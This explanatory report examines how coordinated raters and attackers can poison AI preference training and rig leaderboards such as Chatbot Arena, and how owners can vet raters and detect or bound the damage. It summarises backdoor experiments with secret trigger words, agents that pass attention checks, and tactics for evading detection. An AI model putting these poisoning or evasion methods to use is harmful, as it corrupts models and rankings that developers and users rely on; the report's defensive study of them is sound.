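The attack barely affected the models' general ability. After training with data access, for instance, Zephyr scored 62.9% on a short test of academic knowledge, compared with 63.2% before. The researchers informed the main developers of the weakness and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't examine.

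### Comparing the experiments

| Experiment | Models trained | What the attacker controls | Poisoned ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, reward model | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Prompts and ratings | 0.5% | Prefers harmful answers when it sees a secret word |
| Rando and Tramèr, assistant | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Prompts and ratings | 5%, or 3% for one topic | Obeys harmful requests containing the word |
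| Wang and colleagues | LLaMA, 7B | Ratings | 5% | Longer answers to 73% of prompts |
| Kusaka and colleagues | Phi-3.5-mini; Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Ratings | 3.5% to 4.6% | Longer answers |
| *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* | Pythia and Qwen | Whole comparisons | 10% | Negative stance on AI in 30% and 7% of tests |
| Hillel and colleagues | Zephyr, 7B | Prompts and thumbs | 10% | False or insecure option chosen in 51% to 81% of tests |
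| Yang and colleagues | Simplified DPO on fixed features | Ratings | 2.5% and 14% | Reaches a goal known to be within reach |

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites seven papers with experiments showing that this kind of training is vulnerable to poisoned preferences. They include work by Pathmanathan and colleagues, which Hillel and colleagues cite on how poisoning affects safety behaviour. Wu and colleagues tested attackers who knew the reward model and attackers who didn't, and found, according to Kusaka and colleagues, that existing defences gave limited protection.

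The published experiments may exaggerate the danger, since researchers have less reason to write up an attack that failed. Most also used goals that suited the method, such as length or a secret word. None of the experiments in the table tested coordinated ratings on a political question against honest ratings that disagreed with them.

The shares are also less comparable than they look in a single column, because they are fractions of different totals. Rando and Tramèr's 5% is a share of the comparisons about harmlessness. The same 2,100 comparisons would be only 1.3% of the wider Anthropic collection, in which Kusaka and colleagues count about 161,000. Likewise, the 200 ratings in the rent example are a third or 0.2%, depending on which total we use.

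### Whether the number or the share matters

Collecting more ratings makes an attack harder if the attacker needs a fixed share of them, but not if a fixed number is enough. The evidence on which is the case seems to conflict.

Hillel and colleagues think the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, their model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. They cite a 2025 paper by Souly and colleagues, who found that poisoning a language model takes a nearly constant number of examples, however large the training set is. But Souly and colleagues poisoned the text that models learn to imitate, not preference ratings, so we can't infer from their result how many false ratings it takes to overcome honest ones.

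Rando and Tramèr suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. Their attack worked less well when the model was trained twice on data that was 3% poisoned than when it was trained once on data that was 5% poisoned, although the first model saw more poisoned prompts in total. This is weak evidence, because repeating an example is not the same as adding a new one.

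The theory also favours the share. Nika and colleagues, whose 2025 analysis Yang and colleagues summarise, showed that an attacker who injects comparisons may need a number that grows in proportion to the original dataset. Yang and colleagues derive a related limit for changed ratings. In their simplified version of DPO, the number of changes must be at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger \rVert}{2\beta}$$

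The quantity g† measures how strongly training on the honest ratings would pull a model away from the attacker's goal if the model had already reached it. A single changed rating can cancel at most 2β of that pull. If the developer doubles the number of honest ratings that oppose the goal, the pull roughly doubles, and so does the minimum number of ratings the attacker must change.

Ratings unrelated to the goal exert little or no pull, which probably explains most of the conflict. The 10,000 ordinary examples in Hillel and colleagues' experiment came from a general dataset and would seldom have contradicted a false headline about the stock market, so they diluted the attack but did little to oppose it. The researchers suggest that clean feedback mostly pushes in unrelated directions.

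In the rent example, if the developer adds 100,000 comparisons about cooking and programming, the group still needs 200 ratings, although they now make up only 0.1% of the dataset. If the developer doubles the ratings on rent caps from 400 to 800, with the same split, the group needs 400. It needs a constant share of the ratings on the question, so collecting more data helps only if the new ratings concern subjects that a group might target.

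Random sampling doesn't help either. If the developer trains on a tenth of the ratings, about 40 honest and 20 coordinated ratings on rent caps will remain, the same split as before.

### How far this applies to contested values

The best reason not to worry too much about coordinated raters is that honest raters will often oppose them. Nobody had rated answers about the invented animals before the attacker did, but many people have views on abortion, immigration or rents. On a subject that attracts thousands of ratings, a small group is unlikely to outvote everyone else. Pre-training also makes a model's values harder to shift. Even the models that Agarwal and colleagues trained entirely on one country's preference pairs kept most of their original distance from that country's values. A group that supplies only a fraction of the ratings should usually shift a model less, at least on a broad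 set of values.

Those protections are weakest on subjects that few people rate. Raters pushing a slant on abortion would meet plenty of disagreement, while those pushing one on a local referendum, a small religious group or a brand of sunscreen might meet almost none. A model may not learn much from a handful of comparisons, so the formula will underestimate the effort needed on the rarest subjects. But Hillel and colleagues saw a measurable effect from 100 examples, and a group could produce that many in an afternoon.

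A group can also change how a model treats some users without changing it for everyone. Williams and colleagues' chatbot changed its behaviour only towards the 2% of users who rewarded bad answers. If a model can distinguish the people who rated it from other users, the relevant pool contains only ratings from similar people and may be small.

It is also uncertain whether larger models are harder to skew. Kusaka and colleagues proved that adding features to a model while keeping the existing ones fixed never lowers the minimum number of ratings an attack needs. That would make larger models at least as hard to skew, but real training also changes the existing features, so the proof no longer applies. Most of these experiments used models of 13 billion parameters or fewer, and there seems to be no public test on a leading company's full training process. Such a company could run one by adding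 a known number of slanted ratings to a copy of its data.

### Doing the sum for a real programme

An owner can begin by listing the subjects that someone might want to influence and counting the comparisons on each in which the two answers take different sides. The split on those comparisons among raters with no known connection to one another then gives a starting share for the formula.

The number of people needed depends on the rating rules. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors ranked answers to an average of roughly 800 prompts each. A contractor free to choose the subject could have supplied the 200 ratings on rent caps single-handedly. With a limit of five ratings per person on any subject, the same result would take 40 people or 40 accounts. If prompts were assigned at random, a third of the pool, or about 13 of the 40 contractors, would have to follow the same plan.

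The answer roughly indicates how much effort a group would need, and the owner should adjust it for the training method. If a developer trains the model hard towards the top-scoring answer, a lead of a few ratings may be enough. If thumbs ratings are one of several reward signals, the group's lead also has to outweigh whatever the other signals reward. If the calculation for a subject gives a few dozen ratings, the cheapest remedy may be to commission several hundred more from people the owner has chosen at random.

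## Recruiting and vetting raters

Once owners know how many coordinated ratings would change a result, they can try to keep out the people who might supply them. Vetting starts with recruitment and an identity check, followed by a screening test and instructions. The owner then checks raters' answers as they work and removes raters who do badly. These steps are good at catching careless or unqualified people, but much less effective against someone who rates carefully and slants only a few answers.

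### Open or invited recruitment

An open programme takes anyone who applies, so a group can send all its members. Inviting people at random makes this much harder. Suppose 50 members of a charity belong to a survey panel of 100,000 people, and a developer invites 1,000 panellists at random. On average, fewer than one of the 50 would get an invitation. If the developer offered the same 1,000 places to volunteers, all 50 could take part.

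In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people in five countries, matching each national population on traits such as age, gender and education. They also collected 233,319 comparisons of AI answers from raters in those countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Balancing a pool demographically doesn't guarantee a fair mix of opinions, because a coordinated campaign can include people of every age.

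Raters also need answers that reflect different values. When 21 language models each wrote four separate answers to everyday questions, on average only 15% of the sets of four included an answer that favoured traditional values. This rose to 60% when researchers asked for four answers representing diverse values in a single request. The second method gives raters a real choice between values, but it also gives a coordinated group more pairs of answers where biased ratings could shift the model's values.

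### Checking identity

People can get round an identity check meant to limit them to one account each by buying someone else's account, as the resale of Outlier accounts shows. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes a similar trade in worker IDs for Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. A check at sign-up can't show who is using the account a month later, so anyone relying on identity checks needs to repeat them.

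Even a perfect check only stops one person from posing as 50. Fifty members of a charity have 50 genuine passports.

### How OpenAI screened InstructGPT's raters

OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, published in 2022, is an unusually well-documented historical case. The company scored applicants on four criteria:

- how often they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political
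- how often they agreed with its researchers' rankings of model answers
- how well they wrote answers to sensitive prompts, on a scale of 1 to 7
- which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about

OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise sensitive content in many areas, but it could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it included the last question. It looked for 75% agreement on each of the first two criteria and a score of 6 on the third, but made the final choice subjectively.

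OpenAI also hired raters from the same suppliers without giving them the test, and kept their ratings out of the training data. These unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team. The test was mainly meant to find people who could handle sensitive content, so the screened team's lower agreement doesn't show that the test failed, but there is no sign that it made ratings more uniform.

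Both groups preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's by similar margins, so screening doesn't seem to have selected people with unusual tastes in ordinary answers. The comparison provides little evidence about contested values, because only about 1% of the prompts asked for a moral judgement.

### Screening today

More recent programmes often recruit specialists. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, built with more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions. The companies Scale AI and Translated supplied the raters. Raters needed a relevant degree to judge science answers, experience as a software engineer to judge code, and fluency to judge answers in other languages.

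Other programmes test applicants directly. *PLLuM* (2025), a family of Polish language models, admitted only raters who agreed often enough with experts during a trial period. *EgoNormia* (2025), a benchmark of how well AI understands social norms, paid 350 people $1 each to take a screening test, and 33% passed. That comes to about $3 per person accepted, so a test can be cheap even when most applicants fail.

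### What a pass mark catches

A gold question is a test item with a known correct answer. Suppose a screening test has 20 of them, each with two options, and applicants need 15 correct answers to pass. If an applicant gets each item right with probability p, their chance of passing is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=15}^{20} \binom{20}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{20-k}$$

A rater who guesses has a 50% chance of getting each item right and passes the test 2% of the time. A careful rater who is right on 85% of items passes 93% of the time. An equally careful rater who plans to slant their answers to contested questions is just as likely to pass, because the test doesn't include any contested questions.

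Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 300 guess, 650 are careful and honest, and 50 are careful members of a coordinated group. About 6 guessers, 606 honest raters and 47 group members will pass. The test removes nearly all the guessers and raises the group's share of the pool from 5% to 7%.

Removing guessers doesn't make the group's task harder either, unless the owner uses the savings to buy additional careful ratings. In the rent-cap example, honest raters opposed a cap by 240 to 160. Suppose half of those 400 ratings were guesses, split evenly, and the careful half opposed the cap by 140 to 60. Without the guesses, the lead is still 80, so the group still needs 80 added ratings to tie. If the owner spends the savings on replacing the guessers with equally careful raters, the count becomes 280 to 120 and the group needs 160.

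Raising the pass mark can also exclude good raters. *HPSv3* (2025), a project on people's preferences between AI-generated images, required 16 correct answers out of 20. At that mark, a guesser would pass 0.6% of the time and our careful rater 83%. The test items came from 600 pairs of images judged by 20 professional artists, who reached a reported 80% "convergence rate". If this means that a typical artist matched the agreed answer 80% of the time, more than a third of such artists would fail the test.

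### Instructions

Instructions define what counts as a correct answer, and they should also specify which of Coyne's three roles the raters have. OpenAI revised InstructGPT's instructions during the project, so a change in the ratings from one month to another could come from the revised wording.

The company that manages the raters may also influence how they rate. Scale AI's raters on the NVIDIA project often called one answer clearly better, while Translated's tended to choose "slightly better". Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that Scale may have trained its raters, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgements, but note that Translated's raters may have had easier prompts. An owner who saw this difference without knowing who managed each rater might mistake it for coordination.

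### Gold questions during the work

Raters who pass a test may stop trying afterwards, so owners mix gold questions into the real work. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a study of AI models that judge videos, used Mechanical Turk workers with at least 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more. It made 10% of the items trivial attention checks and discarded every rating from any worker who failed.

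Rejecting raters for a single mistake can exclude careful workers. Someone who gets 98% of easy questions right has a one-in-three chance of missing at least one of 20. The rule also does little to catch coordinated raters, who have no reason to get easy questions wrong on purpose.

Owners can also repeat a question later to see whether the rater gives the same answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But they say that judging one person's consistency takes at least 15 to 20 repeats, which at 5% means giving that person 300 to 400 items. NVIDIA's raters averaged roughly 19 to 32 ratings each on the pairs it kept, so this check would reveal little about most of them.

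### Inconsistent raters

One PRISM participant three times saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a standard greeting, and scored the exchange 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks, and that demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of it, so an owner can't screen it out by asking applicants about themselves.

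Their finding that removing inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100. The filter removed raters whose inconsistency was above the median, which was about half of them. The researchers then repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority's view on whether it was harmful. The more consistent raters tended to give higher harm scores, so a filter meant to improve quality also made the combined judgement stricter.

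The 18.6% figure should be interpreted carefully, because discarding half the raters by any rule would probably change some close verdicts. The researchers report in an appendix that 17 verdicts changed when they used only the more consistent raters, and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent ones.

None of this is evidence of coordination. The study compared how much a person's scores varied across prompts on the same theme with how much they varied across random sets of prompts that person had rated. A group's plan might require giving every prompt on one theme the same score, and anyone who did so would look perfectly consistent. The filter could therefore remove honest people who are unsure and keep everyone who follows the plan.

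### Agreement checks and removal

When several people rate the same pair, an owner can remove those who often disagree with the rest. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), an earlier NVIDIA dataset, Scale AI removed ratings from people it considered untrustworthy or whose agreement with others was consistently low. This check would rarely catch someone who slants only their ratings on moral questions. If those questions make up 1% of the work, as they did for InstructGPT, slanting all of them lowers a rater's overall agreement by at most about one percentage point.

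In the later NVIDIA dataset, three to five raters scored each pair of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better). Wang, Zeng and colleagues kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped the pair if even those differed by more than 2. The remaining ratings agreed closely, at 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but this is partly because the filtering had removed ratings that disagreed.

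Such a filter can favour a coordinated group. Suppose three honest raters give a pair scores of 2, −1 and −2. These scores are too far apart, so NVIDIA would have dropped the pair. If two coordinated raters join them and both give 3, the three closest scores become 3, 3 and 2. The pair now stays in the dataset as a strong preference for the answer the group wanted.

### Judging users without a test

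Gold questions don't suit ordinary chatbot users, who come with their own questions and don't have to answer the developer's. But ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers to the same prompt for comparison, and *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) proposes a check based on such comparisons. The developer takes one answer from a stronger model and the other from a weaker one. Attentive users should choose the stronger model's answer more often, while careless users will choose each about half the time.

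Cai and Li give each user an attentiveness level η, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who chooses as carefully as an ideal rater. If the population prefers the stronger model's answer with average probability μ, the user picks it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(\mu - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user would choose the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a user choosing at random would do so about 25 times. An algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among all users and then how attentive each person probably is. The developer has to know μ fairly well, because an attentive user when μ is 0.6 looks exactly like a mostly careless one when μ is 1. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few dozen comparisons judged by engineers or language experts.

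They tested the method on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to make the attentive choices. With μ at 0.74, a model trained on all users' ratings beat the original model 60% of the time. Training only on ratings from the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised this to 64%. When both answers came from the same model, so that μ was 0.5, filtering gave no improvement.

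The method isn't designed to detect slanted votes. Suppose a careful user slants 5 of 50 comparisons by picking the answer that fits their opinions, regardless of which model wrote it. They would still pick the stronger model about 36 times, only one fewer than an honest user. But someone who sincerely prefers the weaker model's style would look careless, and their votes might not count.

### AI agents posing as raters

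Attention checks work only if passing them takes a person who is paying attention. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard online survey checks. He did not test rating programmes, but they use similar checks and often recruit from the same platforms as surveys.

In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for checks that still catch AI agents. They tried 12 on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that caught many agents but very few people. The most effective detected unnatural typing. Others used hidden instructions that only software would read, or questions that AI can answer but most people can't. Every commercial agent with simple instructions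 failed at least one of the five checks, compared with 2.4% of the people.

The share of respondents who failed on seven online platforms ranged from 6% on Prolific to 41% in a sample recruited through Mechanical Turk, which has since closed to new customers. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific and another of whom used to advise it, argue that Westwood and others have overstated the danger. Prolific's low failure rate gives their argument some independent support, but the Mechanical Turk rate suggests that the choice of platform matters a great deal.

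One agent escaped detection completely, but its designer knew all the tests in advance and could practise on them. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues therefore advise changing the tests often. Using the agent to complete a survey that paid $1 cost $6.23, so nobody would run it for the money, but a group that wants to slant a model doesn't need to make a profit. Even at one rating per session, the 200 ratings in the rent-cap example would cost about $1,250, plus the cost of the accounts. The typing test works only if raters type something, which they don't do when they click a thumbs-up button. That gives owners another reason to ask raters for a written explanation, as NVIDIA did.

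Real people who consult a chatbot are harder to catch. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste text on a page with an open question, though not all of them were necessarily using AI. If a hundred raters ask the same chatbot which answer is better, its choice may enter the data a hundred times, with much the same effect as coordination. NVIDIA banned its raters from using such tools.

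### The price of vetting

A test scored against the developer's answers selects people who agree with the developer. That is reasonable for questions such as whether code runs or which image is sharper. Now suppose 5 of the 20 gold questions in our example are about contested values, and the developer marks its own view as correct. The table shows each applicant's chance of getting 15 right.

| Applicant | No contested items | Five contested items |
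|---|---:|---:|
| Guesses | 2% | 2% |
| Careful, shares the developer's views | 93% | 93% |
| Careful, disagrees on all five and says so | 93% | 9% |
| Careful, disagrees but gives the expected answers | 93% | 93% |

Adding contested questions when vetting raters removes most honest dissenters but none of the people willing to hide their views until they have the job. This helps a coordinated group, because some of the honest raters removed might have opposed its slant.

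An owner who wants raters to apply company policy may accept this, since those raters need to know the policy even if they disagree with it. If the owner instead wants to learn what the public thinks, they should score the test only on questions whose answers people on both sides accept, and invite raters at random to get a fair mix of views.

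## Looking for coordination in the ratings collected

A careful rater with a slant can pass an identity check, a screening test and every gold question, so the owner also has to examine the ratings themselves. Coordinated raters share something, such as a message, a voting guide or an employer. That link may be visible in the timing of their ratings, the equipment they use, the subjects they choose and how often they agree.

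### Traces and how far a group can hide them

| Trace | Possible innocent cause | How a group can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Many ratings within a few hours | A news story | Spread the work out |
| Accounts on one device or network | A family, office or university | Use members' own phones |
| Concentration on one subject | A job or a hobby | Do a lot of other rating |
| Unusual agreement | A shared conviction | Cast some votes against its own side |

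A group can change its timing or equipment without losing any influence. Device checks are mainly useful against one person running many accounts. They would not detect fifty members of a charity who each rate from their own home.

The other two traces are harder to hide, because they come from the behavior that gives the group its effect. In the rent-cap example, rents make up 0.4% of all comparisons. For rents to make up the same share of a member's own ratings, a member who gave five ratings on rents would have to give 1,250 in total, and 40 such members would have to give 50,000. Even without these extra ratings, though, members could pass for enthusiasts, since many honest users also keep to a few subjects.

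Disguising agreement takes less effort. If each member votes against the group's side 10% of the time, the group needs about 267 added ratings instead of 200 to turn the 60% majority against rent caps into a 60% majority for them.

### Voters who favour one model

Chatbot Arena's developers have worked on detection with outside researchers. In August 2024, Huang, Nasr and colleagues told the site that voters could identify its unnamed models, and three of the site's developers joined them as co-authors on *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025). The team estimated that an attacker could alter the ranking with roughly a thousand votes, and ran every simulation on a copy of about 1.67 million past votes.

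The attacker in these simulations asks a question, works out whether the target model wrote either answer, and votes only if it did. Asking "Who are you?" revealed the model's family more than 90% of the time, but the site's filter for model names would discard most of those votes. A simple classifier that counted the words in each answer could identify most models with 95% accuracy. Collecting its training data for 200 prompts cost at most $440.

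| Model | Change in place | Votes | Questions asked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| GPT-4o | 3rd to 2nd | 903 | 60,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 128th | 126 | 10,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

In the paper's results, six of the eight one-place moves among the top models took between 163 and 903 votes. The other two took 1,236 and 3,125, although according to the paper's text every such move took fewer than 1,000. Low-ranked models were easier to move because they usually had fewer votes to outweigh.

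The attacker asked roughly 65 questions for every vote because the target model rarely appeared. A site that counts questions as well as votes can look for this pattern. Min and colleagues' attack would not produce it, because the attacker votes on every comparison.

### Making votes expensive

Huang, Nasr and colleagues judged each defence by how much it adds to the attacker's bill:

$$\text{cost} = \left\lceil \frac{N}{m} \right\rceil c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{classifier}}$$

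N is the number of actions (questions or votes) the attack needs, m is the maximum number of actions one account may perform, and each c is a price. Without defences, one account is enough and each action costs almost nothing, so the total is about $440.

Besides its checks for bots and odd voting patterns, Chatbot Arena already limited how fast people could vote. When the paper came out, the site's developers were adding a login and reCAPTCHA. A login makes accounts more expensive for an attacker, while most honest visitors already have the email address or phone number they need. Losing anonymity may also change how people use the site. Limiting the number of actions per account forces the attacker to obtain more accounts. The team suggests basing the limit on ordinary use, for example the median, but a limit at the median would restrict about half of honest users.

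The site could also refuse repeated prompts, so that the attacker has to train a new classifier for each one, at a cost of about $2.20. Raising GPT-4o from third place to second took 903 votes and 60,000 questions. The attacker would pay about $2,000 if the site refused only prompts that someone had already used in a vote, and $132,000 if every question had to be new. Neither rule does much against a developer promoting its own model, because the developer can recognise the model's answers from its server records or a hidden watermark.

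The Chatbot Arena paper reports no known attempt to manipulate the platform's ranking. This is reassuring only to the extent that the platform's checks would have detected one.

### Comparing a voter with everyone else

To find malicious voters, the team proposed measuring how unusual each person's votes are. From past votes, the site estimates the probability that an ordinary user would make each choice, and combines them:

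$$T = -2 \ln \prod_i P(x_i \mid \text{ordinary user})$$

Here x_i is the user's choice in comparison i, and unlikely choices make T larger. The site then simulates many ordinary users and flags anyone whose T exceeds 99% of the simulated values.

This test could identify attackers who always voted for their target and otherwise chose at random. Attackers who followed the public ranking when voting on other models easily evaded it. The team responded by publishing a slightly altered ranking, so that anyone who copied it would also copy its errors. Larger alterations made attackers easier to detect but also made the ranking less accurate.

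Even a good test of this kind flags many honest users. At the 1% significance level, it flags about 100 of every 10,000. If there are also 50 attackers and the test catches them all, about two thirds of the users it flags are honest. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a user further, but isn't enough to justify a ban.

The test also assumes that honest users have similar tastes in models. But honest users disagree about abortion, so a sincere rater with an unpopular view could look as unusual as an attacker. Huang, Nasr and colleagues concede that it would be almost impossible to stop someone who could hire many people to cast ordinary-looking votes.

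### Helpers and trolls on BlenderBot 3

In 2022, when Meta opened its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public, its researchers studied the related problem of how to learn from helpful users while ignoring trolls (Ju, Xu and colleagues, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*). In their test, simulated users each labelled about ten existing messages as safe or unsafe. In the main version, half the users were trolls who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

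The researchers trained models on part of the data, had them predict the remaining labels, and treated labels that disagreed with the predictions as suspicious. They could then remove individual labels, whole users or both. The table shows how often a safety classifier trained on the data left after this removal was wrong about new messages. With no trolls, it was wrong 4% of the time.

| What the developer removes | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who submit only subtle abuse and call it safe |
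|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 31% | 21% |
| Suspicious labels | 19% | 31% |
| Suspicious users | 23% | 38% |
| Suspicious users, then suspicious labels | 12% | 28% |
| All the trolls' data, using perfect knowledge | 8% | 5% |

The combined method worked best against ordinary trolls. It found 83% of the bad examples, but only 54% of what it removed was bad.

When trolls specialised in subtle abuse, all three kinds of removal made the classifier worse than removing nothing. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because nobody had labelled such messages correctly. A group rating an obscure subject could create the same problem. If it supplies most of the ratings, a model trained on them will predict the group's view, and the few honest raters will look suspicious.

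The researchers also took 527 messages from 81 real BlenderBot 3 conversations and had three crowdworkers judge each one. A method that considered a user's other messages identified bad messages more accurately than one that examined each message alone. This supports judging people by their whole record, as Cai and Li's later attentiveness check does. But the BlenderBot users in this sample hadn't rated anything, and the simulated trolls acted separately, so the study is not evidence about detecting coordinated groups.

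### How much agreement is suspicious

To find a group, the owner has to compare raters with one another. Suppose 1,000 raters answer the same 30 contested questions, and opinion on each splits 60 to 40. Two independent raters agree if both take the majority side or both take the minority side, which happens with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The chance that they agree on at least 28 of the 30 questions is

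$$\sum_{k=28}^{30} \binom{30}{k}\, 0.52^k\, 0.48^{30-k} \approx 0.0000012$$

About one pair of raters in a million would agree this often by chance. A thousand raters form 499,500 pairs, so the owner would expect fewer than one such pair. Finding one would still not prove that the two raters coordinated.

Suppose that 50 of the raters honestly share a minority view and each takes its side 90% of the time. Any two of them would agree on 82% of questions on average, and about 7% of such pairs would agree on at least 28 out of 30. The 50 raters form 1,225 pairs, so about 90 pairs would pass the threshold without any coordination, compared with only 45 pairs from ten people who followed a common plan exactly.

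Moving the threshold doesn't solve the problem. If the members of a coordinated group depart from their plan at random 10% of the time, they agree with each other exactly as often as the honest minority does. Coordinated raters therefore can't be distinguished from honest raters who share a view by agreement alone.

Many programmes couldn't compare raters this way. If 1,000 raters each judge 300 of 100,000 comparisons, chosen at random, and each comparison gets three ratings, two raters will share less than one comparison on average. To measure agreement, an owner needs to give all raters some of the same comparisons.

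### Telling a plan from a conviction

Questions unrelated to a group's cause are a good place to look for coordination. People who care about farm animals may agree about veal recipes, but their shared concern gives them no reason to find the same explanation of compound interest clearer. On ten unrelated questions that each split raters evenly, about one in a thousand pairs of independent raters would give the same ten answers. If many pairs in a suspected group match on all ten, the raters may be copying one another, or one person may be running several accounts.

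The owner can also examine the group as a whole. If 50 honest people each take the minority's side 90% of the time, about five should dissent on each question, and all 50 would agree only about 0.5% of the time. Complete agreement on several questions would be strong evidence that they had coordinated, unless nobody with that conviction could disagree on those questions.

A voting guide may also lead its followers into mistakes. Suppose the owner suspects that members of the animal charity are choosing any answer that mentions how farmers keep calves. The owner could show them one answer that mentions this but gets the facts wrong, and another that leaves it out but is accurate and equally sympathetic to the animals. Sincere members who read both should often prefer the accurate answer, while members following the rule would keep choosing the inaccurate one.

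Changes over time can also point to coordination. If 30 raters reverse their position on the same day, and nothing in the news or the instructions explains it, someone may have told them to. Identical phrases in their written reasons would strengthen the case. The best evidence is direct, such as a copy of the guide, a record of payments or a member's own account.

Even then, a shared plan doesn't prove that the ratings are insincere.

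### Stating what the checks may have missed

An owner who finds no coordination can still calculate how much undetected coordination it would take to change a result. In the rent-cap example, the honest raters' side leads by 80 (240 to 160). It would still lead if 79 forged ratings were added for the other side, or if 39 of its own ratings were switched to the other side.

This count covers only the ratings collected, which may differ by chance from what raters in general prefer. In *Certified Corruption Budgets*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) developed a method for model rankings that allows for both chance and manipulation. In it, a hypothetical gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on the leading side at each vote. In a simple version, each vote for that side multiplies the stake by 1.1 and each vote against it multiplies the stake by 0.9. If the side has no real advantage, the stake has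 at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

With 240 votes for and 160 against, the stake ends at about 410. A forged vote can have multiplied it by at most 1.1, and dividing 410 by 1.1 a total of 31 times still leaves more than 20. The result therefore tolerates 31 forged votes. In general, the number tolerated is

$$\left\lfloor \frac{\ln(K/20)}{\ln 1.1} \right\rfloor$$

where K is the final stake and the brackets mean rounding down. A changed vote can turn a factor of 0.9 into 1.1, so the result tolerates only 15 of those. Applying this to opinions assumes that the honest ratings are independent, for example because each comes from a different person.

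Khosravi and Huo ran 14 bet sizes at once on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. The models in that data are old, but the contrast between clear and close results is still useful.

| Claim | Votes between the two | Wins minus losses | Forged votes tolerated | Changed votes tolerated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B beats Llama 3 8B | 14,858 | 2,287 | 2,056 | 1,009 |
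| Claude 3 Opus beats a GPT-4 preview model | 7,190 | 222 | 11 | 5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo beats Claude 3 Opus | 6,470 | 69 | Not certified | Not certified |

"Not certified" means that the votes, even if they are all genuine, don't establish the order at this level of confidence. Certifying an order is harder when the confidence level has to hold for many claims at once. In the last 120 days of the data, voters compared 1,963 pairs of models, and the method could certify an order for 613 of them when the confidence level applied to all the claims together.

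The guarantee holds even if an attacker watches the published tolerances and waits for the best moment. In simulations with real votes, a standard confidence interval recalculated as votes came in supported the wrong model 40% of the time when 100 forged votes arrived together, and almost every time when 400 did. The new method supported the wrong model about 1% of the time, as long as it used the stricter calculation when the attacker changed existing votes.

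But the tolerance is measured in votes rather than people. If each account may vote five times on a pair, it takes 412 accounts to exceed a tolerance of 2,056 votes, and one person might control all of those accounts.

The top place in a ranking can be much less secure than most of the places below it. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the fewest votes they could remove to change the leader. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two (0.003%) replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both votes, the new leader had lost to a model ranked below 40th.

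There is no evidence that those two votes were dishonest. The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, and losing two votes at random would almost certainly have changed nothing. They estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking to confirm the change. The search can miss a smaller set of votes that would change the ranking, so failing to find one doesn't prove that a ranking is secure.

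MT-bench, which used expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions, was much more stable. Changing its top-ranked model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%. Huang, Shen and colleagues think the experts and the questions probably explain this, but MT-bench also compared only six models.

*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that reversing three votes, removing five or adding nine would change the leader in an Arena dataset of the same size. The paper also tested a stricter standard, which required one model to overtake another by more than the uncertainty in their scores. Meeting it took about 13 times as many changes on average across the paper's datasets. An owner can make a published ranking less fragile by reporting a tie when the gap between two scores is within that uncertainty.

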